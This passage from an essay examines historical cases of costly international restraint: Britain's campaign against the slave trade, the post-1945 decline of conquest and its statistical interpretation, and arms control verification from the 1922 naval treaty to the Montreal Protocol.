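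| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%. They match the published total if exports to West Africa are left out, so Kaufmann and Pape may have counted those exports under the slave trade as well. More importantly, nearly all of the total is business that Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves, and estimating that over sixty years involves a lot of guesswork. The navy, diplomacy, courts and compensation together cost 0.14% a year, which is less than the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996, so the campaign was exceptionally expensive only if the lost business counts.

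The income Britain gave up by opposing slavery probably should count as a cost, at least in part, because people at the time knew they were losing it. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade, though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. Keeping out cheaper foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

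About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. That figure comes from Kaufmann and Pape and includes soldiers, officials and members of inland expeditions. A description of naval historian Anthony Sullivan's book *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* gives a figure of more than 1,500, which covers only naval personnel.

### How a religious minority moved Parliament

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. People who learned about the slave trade were often horrified but did nothing. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, stresses this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it.

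The people who did act were mainly Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans was only part of their motive. Dissenters saw slavery as one piece of a corrupt system that also included the aristocracy and the Church of England, both of which discriminated against them. Many also believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning. Dissenters who feared for England's survival would not have been deterred by more expensive sugar.

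This altruism was also parochial, though in a different sense from Choi and Bowles's. Loyalty to their own church and country led the Dissenters to spend money on strangers. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that concern for foreigners alone may almost never be enough to make a society accept such costs.

The abolitionists organised on a scale new to Britain. They founded a national committee in 1787 and gathered about 390,000 signatures in 1791 and 1792. The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it, and the French Revolution then made every reform look dangerous. Only about thirty members of the Commons were firmly committed to abolition. It succeeded in 1807 because both main parties wanted credit for supporting something popular, and conservatives found it easier to accept than electoral reform. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary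 logroll, politicians trade votes on different issues. Here the parties helped the abolitionists, who had nothing to trade because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else.

Electoral reform in 1832 gave the Dissenters real power. They became about 21% of voters. In elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points, and it would have moved by about 10 points if a quarter of the Dissenters had switched parties. Governments of both parties found it safer to keep chasing slave ships than to stop.

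The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the slave colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this theory as discredited, and the record sugar output of 1805 is strong evidence against it. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, puts more weight on power politics. Victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion, the war with France had made Britain in effect an ally of the former slaves who ruled Haiti, and Parliament did not want the United States to get the moral credit for banning slave imports first. These points help explain why the law passed in 1807 and not ten years earlier, but they explain much less about the 1840s, when Britain was not at war with France and the navy was sending more ships than ever against the slave trade.

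Some evidence for those later decades comes from votes in Parliament. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). This fits a moral explanation better than a commercial one. It is harder to tell whether members believed in the cause themselves or were responding to voters who did, and Kaufmann and Pape's account requires only that voters believed in it.

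Even so, the antislavery cause lost to a larger movement, free trade. In 1846 free trade's supporters got Parliament to begin ending the extra duties on foreign sugar. British shoppers then bought sugar that kept the slave trade going, even as Britain paid for warships to stop it. Demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s.

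### How much of the trade Britain stopped

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. Capturing slave ships accounted for very little of Britain's share. The British navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but about 2.1 million people were shipped across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, an average of 525,000 per decade. The patrols therefore rescued fewer than one in ten.

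Most of the effect came from pressure on the governments that still allowed the slave trade, above all Brazil's. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to search Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and by September Brazil had ratified an old treaty against the trade and passed a law to enforce it. Some historians have given more credit to Brazilian slaveholders' fear of revolts and of yellow fever. *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* (Needell 2002) reviewed the evidence and questioned this view. The timing suggests that British pressure mattered more, but if fears inside Brazil were decisive, the figure of 80% is much too high.

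The slave trade to Cuba ended eighty years after the first national abolition committee was formed. That was much faster than the centuries Soltis and colleagues estimated for replacement, but too slow for the two million people shipped while Britain was trying to persuade other governments. No later agreement could undo the harm done to them.

Naval supremacy made Britain secure enough to accept losses that a weaker country might not have survived, and it let Britain use force. But Britain forced only weaker countries to comply. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. It suspended a search agreement with France in 1845 for similar reasons. France left the slave trade after its 1848 revolution, and the United States agreed to searches only in 1862, during its civil war. *Myths and lessons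 of liberal intervention*, a critical study of the campaign as a model for later interventions, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how Britain's treaties against the slave trade grew into one of the first international systems for enforcing a humanitarian norm by military means. For decades, though, international law mostly protected the slavers. A navy could not normally search another country's merchant ships in peacetime, so a captain could escape by switching to the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches. To prevent this, Britain needed every maritime state to agree to searches, but it never secured agreement from all of them.

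Kaufmann and Pape conclude from this that governments sharing the burden of a moral cause tend to ask whether they are doing more than their share, while a country acting alone can come to treat the cause as a matter of national pride. Such pride helped defeat an 1850 motion to withdraw the African patrols. A single case is weak evidence for a general rule, however, and they chose this one because it was the most extreme they could find.

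Violations were also easy to recognise once the navy had the right to search ships. A ship full of captives is hard to disguise, and the stricter treaties let courts condemn a ship fitted out for slaves even if none were on board. Violations on land were much harder to detect. An abolitionist whom Britain sent to Havana in 1840 pressed the Cuban authorities to register everyone already enslaved there, so that new arrivals would stand out. After a slave revolt in 1844, Cuba instead banned searches of plantations for people brought in illegally.

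## Whether states have stopped conquering one another

For most of history, a state that won a war could keep the land it took. Since 1945, states have rarely taken land from each other on a large scale. If a norm caused this change, it is the strongest example of a norm restraining competition between great powers, and it required them to give up conquest, which had made many of them great powers.

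### How much conquest has declined

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal examined two hundred years of invasion and occupation in *State Death*. She found that violent state death, in which another state ends a country's independence by conquest or occupation, virtually stopped after 1945. The states most likely to die had been those between two rivals, and military power was only weakly linked to survival. States still disappear, but mostly by agreement, as when the two Yemens united and Czechoslovakia split. *what's the difference?* (2022), which quotes Fazal on this point, gives North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 as a probable exception. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as exceptions, though the United States did not change either country's borders.

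The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro counted smaller losses too, including wars in which a state lost only part of its land. Their article *Outlawing war, it actually worked* (2017) gives these averages:

| Measure | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | About 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Land taken per year | 295,000 km² | 15,000 km² |
| A state's yearly risk of suffering a conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

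At the earlier rate, a state had about a 63% chance of suffering at least one conquest in 75 years, compared with about 12% at the later rate.

Hathaway and Shapiro attribute the decline of conquest to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which 63 nations eventually renounced war. Before the pact, international law let a victor keep conquered land. Afterwards, an aggressor could occupy land but not lawfully own it.

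The pact did not prevent the Second World War, and conquest continued for two decades. Hathaway and Shapiro's best evidence is that the original owners got back almost all the land taken in those decades, including land lost well before the war began. China, for example, recovered Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931. The pact could explain these returns, but so could the victors' wish to strip their enemies of their gains. It is more telling that Britain, France and the United States took almost nothing for themselves, although the Soviet Union did take land. Even on this account, the norm took hold only after about twenty years and the deadliest war in history.

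The political scientist Dan Altman objects that the standard data on conquest leave out failed attempts. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva applied this criticism to Hathaway and Shapiro's article. Suppose, for illustration, that states attempt ten conquests in each of two periods, succeeding eight times in the first and twice in the second. A count of successes falls by 75%, although states are just as willing to attempt conquest.

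*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) uses data on attempted conquests and reports that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. This was not true of attempts to take whole states. Before 1945, a state seeking territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today it more often seizes a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hopes that the victim will not fight to get it back.

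Altman calls this a *fait accompli*. The victim has no time to prevent the seizure and can only decide whether to reverse it. Challengers often misjudge how the victim will respond, as Argentina did when it took the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain sent a fleet to recover them. Altman's later book covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and traces many wars since 1945 to such mistakes, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

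Some limits on conquest are older than the pact. In *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) shows that European empires took no formally established colonies from each other between 1815 and 1914, though they had often fought over colonies in the previous century. Goettlich attributes the change to shared legal rules and to a racist idea of civilisation, under which Europeans respected each other's claims while denying the sovereignty of the people they colonised. The empires could still take land from those people, which probably made it easier to leave each other's colonies alone. The restraint did not cover every colonial power, since the United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898.

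### What might have caused the decline

Scholars have proposed four main causes, and each predicts something different:

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Law and norms | Weak states become safer too, and governments refuse to recognise conquests they cannot undo |
| Nuclear deterrence | Nuclear powers and their allies become safer, but other states do not |
| Trade | Conquest declines where trade is high and returns when trade shrinks |
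| American dominance | Conquest declines where the United States opposes it, and its friends get away with more |

Nuclear deterrence can explain why nuclear powers have not tried to conquer each other. But many of the states that became safer had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them, and Britain's weapons did not stop Argentina from invading the Falklands. Engelsberg Ideas' *Revisionism reconsidered* lists more recent attacks on nuclear powers, including Iran's on Israel and India's airstrikes inside Pakistan in May 2025. Those attacks were not attempts to annex land, so they don't show that deterrence no longer prevents conquest. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. An American-led coalition drove Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, out of Kuwait in 1991, but no outside army has tried to drive nuclear-armed Russia out of Ukraine.

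The evidence that trade prevents war is weaker. Europe's great powers traded heavily with each other in 1914 and went to war anyway. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (Choi, 2024) tested a newer version of the theory, that states hesitate to attack a country if they trade with its military allies, and found no effect on war. Hathaway and Shapiro think that outlawing war made trade safer, an argument that *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* in Humanity Journal discusses. If they are right, the ban could partly explain a correlation between trade and peace.

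The view that American dominance has limited conquest fits several cases well. The United States organised the defence of Kuwait but tolerated seizures by friendly states, such as Israel's in 1967 and Turkey's in 1974. However, borders have also held without much American help. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) points to Latin America, where no settled border was disputed again during the Second World War. In Africa, the newly independent states agreed to keep their colonial borders because reopening them could have caused chaos for everyone. The European empires left each other's colonies alone long before the United States could have made them do so.

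A norm against taking land explains why weak states became safer, and why nearly every government refused to recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. But such a norm should have reduced small seizures as well as large ones. Altman finds that seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places have not declined, and concludes that states are still willing to take land but avoid aggression that is likely to start a war.

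The law protects recognised states, so unrecognised ones should have gained the least from it. Douglas Lemke found the opposite in a 2025 book, among groups that control territory without recognition. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the rate at which these groups cease to exist appears to have fallen more than the rate for sovereign states. PRIO interprets this as support for an international society with rules, but if so, the restraint extends beyond what the law covers. That restraint is unreliable, though. In 2023 Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh, whose Armenian government no country had recognised, and nobody reversed the result.

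Altman's explanation, that states became less willing to risk a major war, probably fits the evidence on large conquests best. The norm against conquest may have helped mainly by making borders clear and permanent. Schultz describes how a settled border benefits both neighbours, since people know whose laws apply and businesses can invest without fearing a dispute. Their situation is closer to a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma, so the border can last without anyone enforcing it.

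### Whether the peace could be luck

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence had declined over the long run. *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* points out that he conceded nobody will ever know which century was the worst. The data on wars since 1945 are better, but whether war has declined since then depends partly on what researchers measure. If wars kill the same number of people while the world's population doubles, the risk per person halves. That lower risk matters to individuals, but it doesn't show that states have become less inclined to fight.

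In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force when they had the opportunity, and how deadly their wars became. The use of force fell after the Cold War, but he found no long decline before that, and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

The basic statistical difficulty is that rare events leave long gaps by chance. Suppose that wars of some kind start at random, once every *m* years on average. The chance of having none for *t* years is then

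P(no war in t years) = e^(−t/m)

The 81 years from 1945 to 2026 look quite different depending on the average wait:

| Average wait between wars | Chance of 81 years without one | Years of peace needed to lower this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2% | 60 |
| 50 years | 20% | 150 |
| 100 years | 44% | 300 |
| 161 years | 60% | 480 |

The last row uses Clauset's (2019) estimate, from *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, of how often a war as deadly as the Second World War would occur if nothing had changed. On that estimate, the absence of a third world war is unsurprising, and it would have to last until the 2420s to be convincing evidence of change.

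Smaller wars are more frequent and so provide more evidence. Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Large wars started on average every 6.2 years up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept each war's start date and gave it a size drawn at random from the historical record. In 62% of these simulated histories, some 64-year stretch had as few large wars as the period from 1940 to 2003. If the slower rate continued, the difference would not become statistically significant until about a hundred years after 2003.

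The 62% figure makes luck look more plausible than it should, because it counts a quiet period anywhere in the simulated history, and researchers had reasons to expect a change around 1945 in particular. If large wars arrive at random at their average rate for the whole period, one every 7.5 years, the chance of five or fewer in a single 64-year stretch chosen in advance is about 15%. Luck is still a possible explanation, but a less plausible one.

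Clauset's result also doesn't rule out a change. If large wars had become half as frequent from 1940 on, the test might not detect it until about 2100. Clauset accepts that the underlying causes of war may have changed, but argues that the change cannot have been dramatic.

Other researchers have tried to date any change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) discusses an estimate that battle deaths shifted in 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. *Pi-Change* (2026) presents an algorithm whose results support a long peace, but its users had specified in advance that changes were likely around 1914 and 1939, so those results are not fully independent evidence.

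Wars may not start at random either. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 followed a pattern in which very long gaps are more common than the formula above implies. This makes a long peace weaker evidence of change. But the same pattern means that the longer two states go without fighting, the less likely they are to fight in any given year. Schultz found that new territorial disputes between neighbours likewise become very rare after two decades without one.

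This dispute is about wars, and luck is a much less plausible explanation for the decline of conquest. At Hathaway and Shapiro's earlier rate, there would have been about 78 conquests over 65 years, compared with about 17 at their later rate. Conquests tend to cluster, especially around world wars, which makes the comparison less exact, but it would take a great deal of clustering to produce a gap that large.

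### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. At least 94,700 people died that year in the war between Russia and Ukraine, about 62% of all battle deaths worldwide. In *Conflict Trends*, Rustad (2026) notes that several dormant border disputes had turned violent, and that the trend continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) also lists fighting between India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia.

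These figures do not yet show a general return of conquest. The Uppsala programme counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, and most of the eight conflicts were not attempts to seize large territories. The war in Ukraine is far above Clauset's threshold for a large war, but even the slower rate since 1940 implies a war above that threshold every 12.8 years on average.

Schultz estimates that 80% of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Another 7%, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past two decades. Schultz thinks states are much more likely to fight over borders already in dispute than to reopen settled ones, and the clashes between India and Pakistan fit that expectation. Diplomacy has also continued, with Armenia and Azerbaijan advancing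 a peace agreement at a meeting in Washington in August 2025.

Ukraine is the hardest test, because Russia invaded a country whose borders it had recognised and then claimed to annex large parts of it. Western governments punished Russia with sanctions and armed Ukraine, and few governments have accepted the annexations. But Russia still holds much of that land, whereas Iraq lost Kuwait within seven months of invading it.

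In October 2026, American negotiators reportedly proposed easing Russia's punishment and creating a demilitarised zone in Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces. Under the proposal, Russia would get lighter sanctions and a partial return to normal relations, while Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for investment and European Union membership (Meduza, *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas*, 2026).

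In November, U.S. envoys proposed redrawing the boundaries of Donbas's two provinces, which would have let President Vladimir Putin claim all of Donbas on paper while Ukraine kept the cities it held, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026). Ukraine refused. The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Moscow's demand for about 5,200 km² of Donbas that its army had failed to capture in nearly five years.

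By late November, President Volodymyr Zelensky was willing to freeze the war along the existing front, according to *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026). A freeze would let Russia keep land without giving it legal ownership. Turkey has controlled northern Cyprus on similar terms since 1974, and no other country recognises the state it set up there. *Conquest Is Back* (Fazal, 2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other countries recognise the transfer.

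American policy has made recognition of annexations more likely. In his first term, President Donald Trump recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara. In 2025 he threatened to take over Greenland, the Panama Canal and Canada. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) argue in *Might Unmakes Right* that such threats undermine the ban on conquest. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* warns that the ban has historically depended on American security commitments. People in other countries may also draw lessons from unpunished aggression. Schultz cites an experiment in which Chinese respondents prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to find force against Taiwan morally justified.

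Any settlement in Ukraine also faces a commitment problem, since Russia could accept sanctions relief and attack again later. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that European governments have proposed a "snapback" mechanism for restoring sanctions, along with working groups on ceasefire monitoring and on security guarantees for Ukraine. A snapback can make a breach more expensive and bring punishment sooner. But sanctions work slowly and an army can take land in days, so Ukraine would still need enough military strength to hold out until they take effect.

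## How rivals have limited dangerous technologies

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. Rivals could often have reached the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom make such agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason is that rivals need some way to check on each other. A broken limit on weapons is harder to spot than an invasion, because a government can build a forbidden weapon for years without outsiders noticing.

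### Inspections that reveal too much

The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could end the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival how to attack, because inspectors would learn where the state's other weapons are, how well it guards them and what it lacks.

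Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Full inspections could have proved that Iraq had disarmed, but they could also have helped Saddam Hussein's enemies to kill him. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

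Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it and rewards it for holding back. In each round, a secret effort produces the weapon with probability λ. If it doesn't, the other state detects the effort with probability τ. The agreement deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off the cheater would be if it got the weapon than if there were no deal, k is the loss from trying, and δ is the weight each state gives to the next round. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating.

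If the watching state needs inspectors to reach a high enough τ, a second condition applies:

1 + δA − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A is what the inspecting state could get by attacking, using what it has learned. N is what the other state would have once armed, V is what that state would have without a deal, and 1/(1 − δ) is the total the two states have to share. When the condition fails, what the two states could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than that total, so no offer can satisfy both.

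Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states share benefits worth 1 a year and value each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's, so the total is worth 10. Without a deal, each gets 4 and an arms race wastes the other 2. A state that succeeded in arming would have 8, but each attempt uses up 0.2 and succeeds half the time. A deal then works only if inspections catch most cheating and reveal very little else. They need at least a 78% chance each year of detecting an unfinished attempt to arm, even if they reveal nothing else, and the deal also fails if they raise the value of attacking from 4 to more than about 4.2.

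The model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however tempting the weapon and however slow the response. The inspecting state would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal. That seems too optimistic, because a state that has kept its side of the bargain may have closed its laboratories and lost its experts, so it could respond more slowly than one that had never stopped developing the weapon.

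### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, scientists and policymakers began working on how to control atomic energy, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, presented a plan, calling the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium mines and dangerous plants and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

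The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building bombs. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 without Soviet support, which made the approval worthless. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes that test as effectively ending the chance to create a central authority.

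Inspections would have helped American bomber crews locate Soviet industry, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off was probably severe. The United States had similar worries, and a 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Still, better inspection terms might not have saved the plan, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he showed no sign of wanting to stop it. The plan's ideas about verification outlasted it, and Los Alamos National Laboratory counts nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy.

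### Battleships, which nobody could hide

In 1916 the United States began a huge warship-building programme, and by the end of the First World War it was in an expensive race with Britain and Japan. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap American battleships and naming the British and Japanese ships that should be scrapped too. Three months later the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of their largest warships and mostly stopped them from building new battleships for ten years.

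The treaty had no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new one. Slow construction also gave the other navies time to respond. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but a small excess mattered little.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription can enlarge its army quickly, and a factory that makes airliners can make bombers. Agreements on AI would face a similar difficulty. Inspections could have helped, since the victors of the First World War had used them successfully in Germany, and France insisted that any wider deal include them. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that its safety depended on keeping them secret. If France had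 found out, it would have had little reason to trust Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would discover how poorly defended the Philippines were.

The naval limits held for about fourteen years, though the navies put some of the savings into cruisers until a second treaty limited those in 1930. Japan's naval leaders resented having a smaller quota than Britain and the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Better inspections wouldn't have preserved the limits, because Japan left openly.

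### How inspectors gained access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, twelve years after Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, measure the nuclear material at sites that governments declare. The agency aims to notice within about a month if enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb has gone missing, and within three months if the material is in spent fuel. These deadlines are meant to ensure that missing material is detected while there is still time to respond.

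A neutral inspectorate can ease the trade-off if both sides trust it to keep secrets and report violations. Inspectors can also visit reactors and enrichment plants without learning much about a country's defences, because these sites are large, few and often civilian. Turning nuclear material into a bomb takes less space, and a government can do it on a military base among its other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran therefore provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. Coe and Vaynman think a more intrusive deal might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

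The main weakness of inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was that inspectors looked where governments told them to. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear programme while passing its inspections. A protocol agreed in 1997 gives them wider access, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

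President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The superpowers also had their own reasons for keeping the bomb from others. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

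The United States and the Soviet Union found it harder to inspect each other. Talks on freezing their missile forces failed in 1964. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries signed their first agreement on strategic arms, SALT I, which relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Satellites could not count the medium-range missiles the two countries argued about in the 1980s, because these were smaller and their launchers could move at night.

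In the first round of talks on those missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors see radar, stealth technology and industrial processes.

In the second round, American negotiators asked for much less. Inspectors would have continuous access to only one missile factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet factory could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union might still hide a few missiles, but the Americans judged that it could not hide enough to matter. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had been protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength.

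The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Besides the new inspection plan, there was a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985 wanting better relations with the West. But the negotiators were still arguing about inspections after settling most other terms, which suggests that inspections had been a real obstacle.

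Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile in the years after they ended, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### A ban without inspectors

In 1925 governments signed a protocol in Geneva that banned germ warfare but let them keep making the weapons. In 1968 Britain proposed banning the weapons themselves. The next year President Nixon ended the American programme to build them, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

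The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, called Biopreparat, that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

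The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so inspectors would need to see a great deal of a laboratory's work to tell which it is making. From 1995, governments negotiated over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

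The National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, a critic of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP 2026). The Soviet case partly supports this, since the United States raised the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak with Moscow but stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspection alone is therefore not enough, because governments must also be willing to act on what inspectors find.

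### Trade measures and substitutes for ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Nordic governments proposed international limits in 1983. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996.

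The protocol also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped buying many products that contained them. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10 but costs it 0.2 in lost trade for every percentage point of the world market that has joined. The country does better to join only once members make up more than half the market. The trade measures turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They weren't enough to bring in China and India, which joined only after rich countries had agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch.

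Good substitutes made the switch much cheaper. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. But many substitutes were not ready in 1987. Companies developed them faster because they knew regulation was coming, so the agreement was partly a cause of the cheap substitutes as well as a result of them.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The ozone layer changes slowly enough to survive a six-year delay in detection, but that would be far too long for a secret weapons programme to go unnoticed.

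### How long agreement took

| Restraint | Danger recognised | Formal proposal | In force | Working checks | Years from danger to force | Years from proposal to force | Years from danger to checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1944 | 1946 | Never | Never | – | – | – |
| Naval limits | 1916 | 1921 | 1923 | 1923, by espionage | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1944 | 1958 | 1970 | 1972, at declared sites | 26 | 12 | 28 |
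| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925 | 1968 | 1975 | Never | 50 | 7 | None after 101 |
| INF Treaty | 1976, first Soviet SS-20 missiles | 1981 | 1988 | 1988 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1983 | 1989 | 1989 | 15 | 6 | 15 |

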